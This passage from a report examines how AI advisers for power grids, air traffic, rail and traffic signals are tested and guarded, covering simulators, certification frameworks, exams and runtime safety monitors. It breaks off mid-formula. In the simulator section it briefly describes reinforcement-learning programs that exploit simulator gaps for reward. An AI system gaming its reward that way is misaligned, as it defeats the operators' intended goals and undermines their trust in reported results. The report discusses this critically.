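Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. RTE has used it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each entry controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand and renewable output vary and lines go out of service. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, which may overload other lines. The run ends early if the grid collapses, and the score reflects both blackouts and operating costs.

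The grid in the 2022 competition had 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators, 91 loads and seven storage units. In the simulator, equipment at a substation can connect to either of two busbars, the metal bars that join circuits together. Counting both ends of every line, the grid has 532 connections with two positions each. This allows up to 2⁵³² layouts, a 161-digit number, which is too many for any program to check.

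The winning entry was the experimental assistant described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*. In its developers' simulations, switching cut the average amount of redispatch by 60%. The version for human operators starts searching for actions only when the grid enters an unsafe state. It checks whether the grid would survive a further failure after each proposed action and leaves the choice to the operator. Its developers acknowledge that real operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. A high score for handling unsafe states is therefore only indirect evidence of how well the assistant would help with planning, which takes up most of an operator's time.

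A model also needs to work on grid layouts that were missing from its training data, since equipment is often out for maintenance. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) compared ordinary neural networks with two types of graph neural network, which represent the grid as connected points. The best graph network beat the ordinary one on familiar layouts, and both types did better than the ordinary one on unfamiliar layouts. This suggests testing any switching adviser on whole layouts held back from training, as well as on held-back days.

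### What simulators leave out

Grid2Op calculates the grid's steady state at each time step. It does not simulate the seconds in between, when voltages swing, generators speed up or slow down, and protective equipment may disconnect those generators. In a case like the 2003 Italian blackout, it could show the overloaded line but not the collapse that followed.

The simulator's substations are simpler than real ones. A real substation may not allow every connection that the simulator permits, a switch can jam, measurements may be wrong or late, and someone has to carry out the plan. The competition entries act without human approval, so their scores cannot show what would happen if an operator took eight minutes to agree or accepted only half of the plan.

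A reinforcement-learning program may also exploit the simulator's simplifications. For example, if the simulator doesn't penalize switching, the program may perform dozens of operations for a tiny gain. Developers can add a penalty for each switch, but only if they notice the problem.

The best remedy is to repeat the tests on a detailed model of the grid where the tool will be used. TenneT already does part of this with GridOptions. Utilities can also replay past days, particularly storms and unplanned outages, and compare the simulator's flows with the recorded ones. This comparison only covers actions the operators took, but if the simulator cannot reproduce the flows that followed those actions, its results for other actions are unreliable.

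### eGridGPT and digital twins

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) proposes to check advice from a language model using a digital twin, a simulation of a particular real system that its users keep up to date with measurements. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which the laboratory presents as the first research effort to apply large language models to decisions in a grid control room.

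An operator asks a question while live grid data stream in. The language model drafts possible responses, and the digital twin simulates them and discards the unworkable ones. The operator can then add complications, such as a failed communications link. After another round of simulation, a filter removes options that could cause serious disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest.

The design addresses a weakness of language models, which can produce a plausible plan that violates the laws of physics. Choi and colleagues also plan to test the model on the certification exams that human operators take. These exams are designed for candidates who also have training on a specific grid and colleagues to consult, so a good score would show that the model knows procedures but would be weak evidence about its advice during an unfamiliar emergency.

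The only result they report is for a more modest task, matching the different names that grid operators and long-term planners often use for the same equipment. This takes several weeks by hand, and a language model called Mistral 7B did it within a minute. The researchers then used the matches to update a planning model with live data and simulated one event. Power flow on a major route and frequency at one location were very close to those from the operators' own model.

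This is useful because a digital twin built on mismatched names could check a plan against the wrong line. But it tests data preparation on one event. It does not measure how often eGridGPT gives good advice, how often the digital twin catches bad advice, or whether operators decide better with it. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, lists model validation and AI certification among the remaining challenges.

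Argonne National Laboratory has taken a similar approach with GridMind, in which language models coordinate specialised programs for tasks such as scheduling generation and simulating hurricanes. All the numbers, including power flows, come from established engineering tools rather than the language model. The model could still call the wrong tool or supply the wrong assumptions, which would produce a correct answer to a different question. Tests of such assistants should therefore include requests that are ambiguous or leave out a necessary fact.

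### Proving a limit instead of sampling

Simulated tests only cover the cases that someone tries, but for small neural networks, formal verification can cover every case within a stated range.

The method relies on the simplicity of the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons the network reduces to a linear formula. Optimisation software can search through the patterns for the input that produces the worst violation.

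In the two-line example, an engineer could use the software to find the highest output the network would assign to the cheap generator for any demand between 120 and 200 MW. If that output were 99.8 MW, no demand in that range could lead to an insecure plan. If it were 105 MW, the software would also return the demand that caused the problem, and the developer could add it to the training data.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, proved worst-case errors for neural networks that approximate dispatch on test grids with up to 300 buses (connection points). These errors were up to ten times larger than the worst errors found by ordinary sampling. They tended to occur at the edges of the demand range used in training, and they shrank when the neural network was trained on a wider range than it would face in use. An evaluator who samples mostly typical days would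 miss these cases.

The networks in that study had only about 150 neurons in three layers. That still allows up to 2¹⁵⁰ on-off patterns, and the software can check them only because it rules out most of them in groups. The computation required rises steeply with network size, so Mistral 7B, with about seven billion parameters, is far too large for this method. The proofs also used a simplified linear model of power flow, so they do not cover voltage problems, and they do not apply if a heatwave pushes demand outside the stated range. Verification is most useful for a small network with a narrow task, such as estimating generator outputs before a conventional program checks them.

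### What control rooms actually run

GridOptions is still the clearest example of an AI adviser in a transmission control room. Its makers developed the interface with operators and built it largely from open-source software. Simple switching schedules can reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. To show how much the tool helps in practice, TenneT would also need to publish how often operators adopt a schedule and how much redispatch this avoids. Power-flow calculations cannot determine how operators respond to a set of options.

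NESO's survey found software for optimising the layout of the grid "partially developed and operational" at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. It also found evidence that basic versions had cut costs by up to $100 million, though this is not a typical saving. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) records a meeting of six system operators, including those of Britain, Texas and Australia, at which most were still exploring the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, explains how machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations, but it lists applications without documenting their use.

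The California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, has started by using AI on paperwork. In July 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that it would pilot Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI. The tool reads reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been scanning by hand for details that could affect the grid. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel that included the California ISO, describes three deployments as moving from pilot to production. Because OATI sells the software, its account merits further inquiry but is not evidence that the tools work well. A convincing test would have engineers read a random sample of reports in full and count the important outages that the software missed.

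PJM, which runs the largest US grid by customers served, has been openly cautious about AI. PJM (2024) wrote in a paper on its own experiments that AI has enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight", and identified five core needs that an organisation must meet to deploy AI and keep it working. The paper covers readiness and gives no performance figures for an AI adviser in the control room.

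Another common proposal is an alarm assistant, which would help an operator work out which alarm points to the cause when a single fault sets off many at once. NREL's follow-up study suggests using generative AI to connect alarms with possible actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a different research design, in which the software alerts the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its next action. Evaluators could test either type on recorded faults. An assistant that hides the right alarm may be worse than none, so they would need to count the causes it missed or ranked too low.

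| Tool | Organisation | Stage | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT | Deployed for day-ahead advice | Calculated line loads |
| Genie | California ISO | Pilot announced in 2025 | Press and vendor accounts |
| GridCompanion | Fraunhofer | Laboratory control room | Demonstration |
| eGridGPT | NREL | Research | Equipment-name matching and one simulated event |
| GridMind | Argonne | Research | Description of the design |

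VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that GridCompanion, an assistant that simplifies analysis for grid operators, was running in a laboratory control room. More tools are likely to follow, because the US Energy Department is funding AI to support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026).

A tool that advises operators may later be allowed to act without them. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, had a decision support tool for control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. Between January and May 2025, it turned this tool, called the Optimizer, into a fully automatic system. Evidence that operators had used the Optimizer safely would not have been enough to justify automating it, because part of the safety may have come from the operators.

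### When many organisations use AI

Most of these tests examine one tool on one grid, so they cannot reveal problems that arise when many organisations on the same grid adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explored this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for the US research organisation RAND.

The paper adapts a game-theory model whose players are power generators and load aggregators, which are companies that supply electricity to groups of consumers. It calls the players "operators", but they do not represent control room staff. Generators try to keep their costs down, and aggregators benefit from supplying more power. All players receive a heavy penalty if total supply and demand do not match. At each turn, one randomly chosen player can change its output or load, unless a communications fault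 prevents it.

The player chooses option a with this probability:

Pr(a) = exp[T · u(a)] / Σ exp[T · u(b)], summed over all available options b

Here u is the player's payoff. If T is high, the player almost always takes the best option, and if T is low, the player makes poor choices more often.

The researchers gave some players one of four advantages to represent AI: more options, more frequent turns, fewer communications faults or a higher T. They tried one, three, six, ten and 12 AI users of each type, as well as groups in which only generators or only aggregators had AI. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 turns per run.

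Only the wider choice of options caused serious trouble. Players with AI could move to any permitted level, while the others could move only to levels near their current one. With few AI users, the players' combined welfare rose slowly towards its maximum. As the number of AI users increased, welfare rose faster, but more runs then dropped into a much worse state. Tapia and colleagues are inconsistent about where this begins, because they attribute the same stable result to three AI users of each type in one place and to six in another.

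The collapse probably happens because a player with many options occasionally makes a very large bad move that the next player may be unable to correct. Players without AI can only make small mistakes, which others can correct. When the researchers restricted AI users to nearby options as well, the collapse disappeared. The combined welfare score then settled at about −970,000, which is worse than the roughly −15,000 in the best cases but better than the −4.5 million after a collapse.

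The result depends heavily on how the model represents AI. The original game made no mention of AI and gave every player the full set of options. When Tapia and colleagues reran it, they could not fully reproduce the original results, but some runs collapsed in the same way. The cause seems to be a wide range of options combined with occasional random errors, whoever makes them. The simulations also changed only one advantage at a time, so they do not show whether better choices by AI would offset the danger of having more options. The model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a drop in welfare does not represent a blackout.

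In the paper's model, players without AI have fewer moves available, but nothing represents understanding or confusion. RAND's popular account goes further, describing the players as grid operators and reporting that those without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. Its call for "sandboxes", where companies could test AI before connecting it to the grid, is still sensible. A sandbox should include several organisations using the same adviser, since they may all respond to the same forecast error at once.

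### Towards a common test

NERC, the US grid's standards body, published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024, but utilities do not have to follow it. NERC's more recent work has concentrated on AI as a consumer of electricity. Its 2026 guideline on large loads, described in Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, covers the risks that big computing sites pose to the grid, and NERC plans to follow it with binding requirements. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also issued non-binding principles for using AI in industrial control environments, which Wills summarises for power companies in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*.

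The nearest thing to a shared test method is SAFERai.power, a project from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, PJM, several large utilities, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the project's more than 25 founding members. EPRI plans to produce a list of ways AI can fail, an open-source assessment toolkit and templates for documenting risks. The assessments will be more demanding for some uses than others.

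The templates will cover both AI suppliers and the utilities that use their systems. A supplier can measure optimality gaps and violations on standard test grids, but only the utility can provide data on its own outages, switch restrictions and staff response times. The utility will also need better records than most keep now. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. To catch a plan like Model A's, EPRI's toolkit will have to require results after the loss of each line, with the largest violation reported separately from the average.

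## Testing advice for air, rail and road traffic

A power-flow simulator can rely mostly on physics, but a traffic simulator also has to predict human behaviour, such as a pilot being slow to follow an instruction or a driver speeding up at an amber light. The most detailed plan for testing AI advice under these conditions comes from the aviation safety agency EASA and is still a proposal.

### EASA's levels of AI

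EASA sorts AI systems into levels 0 to 3 by how they divide work between software and people. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes the finer divisions within levels 1 to 3 and uses them to classify prototypes from HAIKU, a European research project.

| Level | Who does what | HAIKU prototype |
|---|---|---|
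| 0 | Software gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None |
| 1A | Software helps with information; a person takes every decision | Dashboard of incidents at Luton Airport |
| 1B | Software also supports the decision | Assistant for a pilot startled by a sudden event |
| 2A | Software proposes a solution; a person approves it or finds another | Runway sequencing aid |
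| 2B | Software chooses and acts; a person supervises and can override it | Cockpit rerouting assistant (2A or 2B) |
| 3A | Software decides and acts; a person steps in only on request | Coordinator for drones and air taxis |
| 3B | Software acts alone | None |

Advisory tools belong in level 1 or 2A. How much evidence a developer needs depends on both the level and how much harm a failure could do.

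EASA published its proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the specifications prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which corresponds to levels 1 and 2. They are not yet binding, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation rules.

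Level 3 appears in a separate document, Proposed Issue 03 of the agency's concept paper on AI. EASA (2026) released it in June for comment until 12 August. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or logic. The document is draft technical guidance with no legal force of its own. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no level 2 or 3A system to be approved before 2035.

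### The evidence EASA proposes

HAIKU's runway sequencing aid, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), illustrates what the proposed evidence would involve. ISA is designed for tower controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain, where arrivals and departures share one runway. A machine-learning model predicts how long, in seconds, each arriving aircraft will take to reach the runway. Conventional optimisation software then works out the order in which aircraft should land and take off.

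The developer starts by defining the operating domain. For ISA, this would include the runway direction, the types of aircraft, the wind and the amount of traffic. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain also specifies which conditions the data have to cover.

EASA, as quoted by Halldale, expects the training, validation and test sets to represent the operating domain, to have origins the developer can trace, and to be independent of one another. ISA's model was trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. That is plenty of data, but all of it came from exercises on a training simulator, so unusual winds or a military aircraft with an odd speed profile could produce errors that the developers have never seen. Splitting landings from the same exercise between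 the training and test sets would also break their independence, because the model would be tested on weather and traffic already in its training data.

EASA's proposal rules out safety-related systems that keep learning while in use. Developers would have to finish training before the system enters service and introduce each new version through a documented change process. Otherwise, the model advising controllers might differ from the one that assessors tested.

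The developer then tests generalisation, which is performance on new cases within the operating domain, and robustness, which is the ability to cope with disturbed or unusual inputs. For ISA, a generalisation test would compare predicted and actual landing times for real arrivals. A robustness test could add small errors to the reported positions and speeds and check whether the recommended order changed. As with grid tools, a good average could hide large errors in rare conditions, such as strong crosswinds.

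The developer also has to show how the system behaves outside its operating domain. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale's article that an AI system may stop answering at the limits of its domain, or produce a made-up answer without alerting the user.

Explanations have to suit the user and the time available. When ISA changes the order, it gives a short reason, such as that a flight is approaching too fast, and can add detail at up to six levels. Under EASA's earlier guidance, explanations should be clear and arrive in time to be useful. Stroeve and colleagues report that controllers liked the clarity of ISA's explanations but that some came too late.

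The human factors evidence covers training, alerts, responsibility, and the user's ability to override the system and recover from its mistakes. One EASA objective is that the system should tolerate users' errors. ISA's developers made this testable by requiring ISA to keep producing recommendations after a controller changes the order by hand. The organisation using the system also has to set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records.

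These requirements give more detail on what to demonstrate than on how to demonstrate it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that regulators have begun to publish high-level principles, but that air traffic management has no detailed published standards for machine-learned models or for the digital twins used to test them.

### Seven steps for a runway sequencing aid

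Stroeve and colleagues, two of whom work at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, propose a cycle of seven steps for assessing such tools during development. They applied it to ISA as follows:

1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria. The team chose seven areas, including safety, human factors, efficiency and liability, and compared each with current operations.
2. Describe the whole system, including the controllers, pilots, procedures and other equipment.
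3. List the conditions that can vary, such as a distracted controller, a shift handover, a blocked radio channel, a wrong arrival estimate or a sudden breakdown of ISA.
4. Combine these conditions into critical scenarios.
5. Assess each area against the scenarios.
6. Put the results together and rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. An area gets more than one rating if the evidence cannot settle it.
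7. Where the uncertainty is too great, improve the assessment and return to step 5.

One scenario depends on how controllers accept ISA's advice. When ISA changes the order, the affected entries on the controller's screen blink for ten seconds. The controller accepts the change by clearing aircraft in the new order and rejects it by clearing them in a different one. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops and the new order stays on the screen.

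Suppose an aircraft is due to land before another takes off. ISA calculates that the departure has time to go first and swaps them, just as something near the runway distracts the controller. The controller misses the blinking, looks back, hesitates over the unfamiliar order and then clears the departure, following the order on the screen. By then the arriving aircraft is too close and its crew has to abandon the landing. This can happen even when ISA's arrival estimate is right, though an error in the estimate would make it worse. The problem arises because ISA cannot distinguish agreement from inattention, so testing the prediction model alone would not reveal it.

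The assessments in step 5 varied greatly in the effort they required. A HAZOP session took seven people one day, and a review against 95 human factors requirements took six people one day. The simulation, with eight sessions in a full tower simulator, took about 90 days and involved eight people.

By the end, the team rated safety, resilience, human factors and accountability between tolerable and acceptable. Responsibility and liability might still be unacceptable. Nobody had defined what the system's developers were responsible for, and a controller who followed bad advice might be held liable for the result. The team concluded that ISA was not ready for testing in an operational environment, and it has not gone into service at Alicante.

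The safety rating is weaker than it looks. Its main support was controllers' opinion that ISA helped them spot conflicts early, rather than a count of conflicts avoided. The simulations did not include deliberately wrong advice, so nobody knows how often controllers would notice a bad sequence. Stroeve and colleagues list testing with wrong advice among the improvements for step 7, along with trying the arrival model on real traffic and running many simulations to estimate the probability of a runway incursion.

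The cycle produced specific design changes, such as displaying the certainty of each recommendation. It also exposed trade-offs. Controllers found ISA's advice rather cautious and thought it ignored their individual styles. Adapting it to each controller might improve efficiency but could increase the organisation's legal risk and make teamwork harder. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their method with any other, so it is unclear whether a simpler assessment would have found the same problems.

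### An exam for air traffic software

Air traffic controllers already have tools that predict when two aircraft will come too close. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that operational tools do not suggest how to respond. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between Britain's air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

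The team tested two programs, Hawk and Falcon, on a simulated version of the basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. Each program controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises that its developers had not been able to practise on. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor gave the final grades.

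In January 2025, Falcon passed only in coordination, and Hawk did not pass in any category. Coordination means handing aircraft to neighbouring sectors as agreed. The developers used the instructors' comments to revise Hawk, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. In August, Hawk passed in coordination, planning and controlling but failed again in safety.

Hawk failed even though all aircraft stayed at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the course rules require. The assessor found one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation as well as maintain it, so that aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. For example, when one aircraft needs to climb through another's path, a controller might let it climb because the two should pass six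 miles apart if the wind and speeds stay as forecast. It is safer to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed.

In a short test, this kind of marking provides much more useful information than counting collisions or near misses would. Three independent exercises without a loss of separation provide almost no assurance, because that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Developers can still use six examples of poor technique to identify what to fix.

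The marks are useful only if instructors largely agree on them. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by software. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they agreed as closely on the software's runs as on the trainees'. The researchers also replayed real trainees' instructions in their simulator. In each exercise, fewer than 8% of aircraft strayed from their original paths by more than 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, and the researchers checked each of those aircraft individually.

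A pass would still have been limited evidence, because the basic course is an early stage of a controller's training and its exam, like those for grid operators, is designed for human candidates. Software may fail on a small variation that no trainee would find difficult.

Hawk and Falcon also gave their instructions directly to simulated aircraft, so the exam assessed the quality of their solutions but not what would happen if a controller received them as suggestions. A controller might reject a sound but unfamiliar plan, and Falcon's highly optimised paths looked less like the techniques that instructors teach. Good advice would also be of little use to a controller if it came too late. In an account published by CANSO, the air navigation industry's association, the project attributes one failure to a lack of processing power, not to the program's method.

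Aerospace America describes a later trial in which a Bluebird program controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London. Human controllers directed recorded traffic in the sector above and then commented on the program's performance. The trial was more realistic than the training course, but the program still worked alone in its own sector. To test it as an adviser, the researchers would need to show controllers its proposals, include some bad ones, and record which ones the controllers accepted.

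Testers would also need to repeat the test over time. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers continually reassess how far they can trust their colleagues and tools. Their behaviour during one day in a simulator may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour after six months.

### How much evidence a low-risk tool needs

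Developers could object that this much testing is excessive for a tool that can do little harm. Few small companies could spare eight people for 90 days to test software that predicts tomorrow's traffic. The FAA's SMART, for instance, makes suggestions that staff review, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. If testing costs more than such a tool saves, controllers will keep using older methods that may be worse.

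EASA says testing effort should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the output. A forecast that staff use only to plan their shifts would need much less evidence than a tool that changes the order of aircraft on a runway. The European Cockpit Association takes a stricter position in Halldale's article. It wants AI in air traffic control to meet the same standards as any other system there, and considers software unsuitable if nobody can follow how it reaches its results.

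EASA's principle seems right, but it is hard to judge in advance how much staff will rely on a tool. A supervisor may check every suggested reroute in the first month but, if the first few hundred were good, only one in ten a year later. The tool and its official purpose would be the same, but the original evidence would no longer be enough. A developer who asks for lighter testing because staff will check the output should have to measure whether staff still check it after deployment.

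### Rescheduling trains

When a train breaks down or a track closes, dispatchers have to decide which trains go first, which tracks they use and which trains to cancel. Suppose an express and a freight train reach the only open track at the same moment. The express needs five minutes to clear it and the freight train needs 12. If the express goes first, the total delay is five minutes instead of 12. But if those five minutes make the freight train miss its slot at a busy junction and wait another 20, the total delay is 25 minutes, and the freight train should go first. Ten trains can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, even without considering alternative tracks.

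Railways already use software to help manage traffic. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a Swiss system that monitors traffic and offers routing options, and an automatic dispatching assistant at Germany's Deutsche Bahn. Traditional systems rely on mathematical optimisation. Researchers are also trying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs, typically one for each train, learn to coordinate in a simulator such as Flatland.

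A developer can test either type by replaying past disruptions and comparing the delay under the software's plan with the delay under the dispatcher's. The comparison is fair only if the software receives just the information the dispatcher had at the time. If the dispatcher expected a track to reopen in 20 minutes but it took two hours, software given the true figure will look far better than it is. The simulator also has to include practical obstacles, such as a driver who is at the wrong station or has reached the end of a shift.

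Even a fair test of this kind measures delay, not safety. Interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from giving two trains conflicting routes, should stop the most dangerous mistakes. But it does not stop a plan that leaves a full train standing in a tunnel on a hot day or sends three trainloads of passengers to one narrow platform, so evaluators would have to count such events separately.

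### Traffic lights

With most advisory tools, a person approves each action, but traffic lights change too often for that. The software that controls them acts directly, although an engineer may approve its general settings. Testers therefore cannot assume that a person will catch individual errors.

A fixed-time signal repeats the same cycle whatever the traffic. An adaptive signal measures traffic with cameras or detectors in the road and gives more green time to the busier direction. A learned controller chooses the next green light using a policy trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, typically with a reward for shorter queues or waiting times.

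Simulation results may not hold on real roads. A real detector can fail and report an empty road, and the simulation may leave out pedestrians. A controller rewarded for reducing total waiting time may keep a single driver on a side road waiting for several minutes, because stopping the main road would delay more people. Simulated drivers keep waiting, but a real driver may decide that the light is broken and drive through it.

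Simulated crash figures are even less reliable. In many traffic simulators, cars always brake in time, so no crashes occur however bad the signal timing is. A separate monitor in the signal cabinet can prevent green lights for conflicting streams, but it cannot prevent a rear-end collision when a light changes unexpectedly. More frequent signal changes could cause more of these collisions even as they shorten queues.

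Only a field evaluation can settle this, and crashes are much harder to measure than delay. A few weeks may be enough to measure delay, because every passing vehicle provides a measurement. Suppose a city installs new signals at 20 junctions that average five crashes each per year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in crashes, it would need a period before the change long enough to record about 1,500 crashes, and an equally long period afterwards. That would take 15 years before and 15 years after, or one year before and one year after with 300 junctions.

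The choice of junctions can also bias the results, because cities often start with those that have just had an unusually bad year, where crashes would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing them with similar junctions that kept their old signals helps to correct for this. Evaluators can get an earlier indication by using video to count near misses and drivers who run red lights, but they still have to show that these counts predict crashes at the same kinds of junction.

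## Independent checks that block unsafe advice

Tests before use cannot cover every situation, so some bad advice will reach operators and doctors unless something stops it. A runtime guard compares each recommendation with explicit limits, such as the maximum load on a power line. If a recommendation breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with a safe fallback.

In automatic control, engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple and safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In decision support, the AI adviser takes the place of the high-performance controller, and the logic is short:

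```
proposal = the adviser's recommendation
if the guard lacks fresh data or runs out of time:
    mark the proposal "unchecked" and use the fallback
else if the proposal breaks any limit:
    block it, record which limit, and use the fallback
else:
    show the proposal to the user
```

In the earlier example of a town with two power lines, a guard would block Model A's plan because the plan overloads one line if the other fails. The operator could then keep the last plan that passed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes this type of fallback for automatic control. The guard works without information about how Model A works, so engineers can verify the guard even if they cannot verify the model.

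According to *Certified Control* (2021), engineers can trust a monitor like this if they isolate it properly and its check is enough to ensure safety. The monitor also has to act early enough for the fallback to work.

### Guards already in use

Control rooms, railways, road junctions and hospitals had independent checks long before they had AI advisers. Most of these checks only warn.

| Guard | What happens when a check fails | Can staff go ahead anyway? |
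|---|---|---|
| Contingency screening on the grid | The software warns the operator | Yes |
| Conflict monitor at a road junction | The signals flash | No, not until a technician fixes the fault |
| Railway interlocking | The signal stays at red | Only under special procedures |
| Short-term conflict alert in air traffic control | An alert appears on the controller's screen | Yes |
| Drug checks in a hospital | A warning appears, or occasionally a block | Usually |

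Contingency screening checks the live grid for N-1 security. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains that a program called a state estimator combines live measurements with a model of the grid to calculate the voltage at each point and the flow on each line. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of individual lines or generators and reports any overload or voltage problem. To guard against unsafe AI advice, a control room could run the same analysis on the grid as it would be after the proposed action.

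Screening a dispatch plan against a list of possible failures catches plans that would overload a line, but a plan that passes can soon become unsafe. Investigators reconstructed the grid as it stood an hour before the August 2003 blackout in North America and tested more than 800 possible failures, none of which broke a limit. After a single line in Ohio disconnected, two of the same failures would have overloaded several other lines. Screening also misses combinations of failures that are not on the list.

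*OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), from MARC, a planning body in the Kansas City area, states that the conflict monitor in a signal cabinet overrides the signal controller if it detects an unsafe condition such as conflicting greens. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* specifies that every signal should then flash red. The monitor checks the voltages in the signal circuits, so it cannot detect a signal head that has been turned towards the wrong stream of traffic. A collision or strong wind can cause this fault, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*.

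Railway interlocking keeps a signal at red until the points are locked in position for the train's route and no conflicting route is set. It does not check the rest of a dispatching plan, such as where trains will have to wait. It depends on the equipment that detects where trains are, and a different system has to stop a train that passes a red signal.

Air traffic control uses short-term conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are too close or soon will be. EUROCONTROL (2017), which coordinates European air traffic, says they can give up to two minutes' warning. They do not cover aircraft without altitude-reporting transponders, and they may come too late if an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly. Staff can also switch them off for certain areas or flights, such as military aircraft in formation.

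In practice the warning is often much shorter than two minutes. *PASS Final report* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) analysed 180 incidents involving conflict alerts or cockpit collision warnings. On average, the conflict alert came 26 seconds before the aircraft lost their required separation en route, and 20 seconds before in the approach area. Controllers took about ten seconds to give an instruction and pilots about another ten to respond, which used up most or all of that time, though aircraft that lose separation are usually still some way from colliding. Controllers did not react to 14% of the alerts. The sample contained an unusually high share of serious incidents, so these figures may not describe ordinary alerts.

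In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), found that the control tower's conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. Wilson (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that such alerts were common in that tower and looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was, and that investigators were concerned about controllers becoming desensitised to them.

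### Prescriptions can be checked, diagnoses cannot

Hospital software can compare a prescription with written rules. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that most alerts checked whether the dose was in range, whether the drug interacted with another, or whether it suited the patient's laboratory results or other illnesses. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing.

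These rules cover only part of what an AI adviser might recommend. Suppose a patient is short of breath because of a blood clot in the lung, but the adviser suggests pneumonia and recommends an antibiotic. The guard confirms that the dose is normal, the patient's kidneys can cope with it and no other drug interferes. The prescription passes every check even though it is the wrong treatment for the patient.

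A grid guard can calculate the load on a line from the laws of physics, but no equation can give the true diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and test results. If one existed, the hospital could use it instead of the AI. Written rules can still help to a limited extent, for instance by requiring a test for clots before a doctor sends certain patients home. COMPOSER also helps by not scoring unfamiliar cases, but this checks only whether the patient resembles the training data, not whether the answer is right.

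A hospital could use a second AI model to check the first one's diagnosis. Disagreement would be a good reason to review the diagnosis, but agreement would be weaker evidence that it is right, because developers may have trained both models on similar records with the same gaps. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating a system offers limited protection against faults that learned components share, and favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors. Nobody has verified the second model either, so it lacks the main advantage of a simple guard.

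### One fault, two failures

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables both a system and its protection. The chance that bad advice gets past a guard is:

P(bad advice gets through) = P(advice is bad) × P(guard misses it, given that it is bad)

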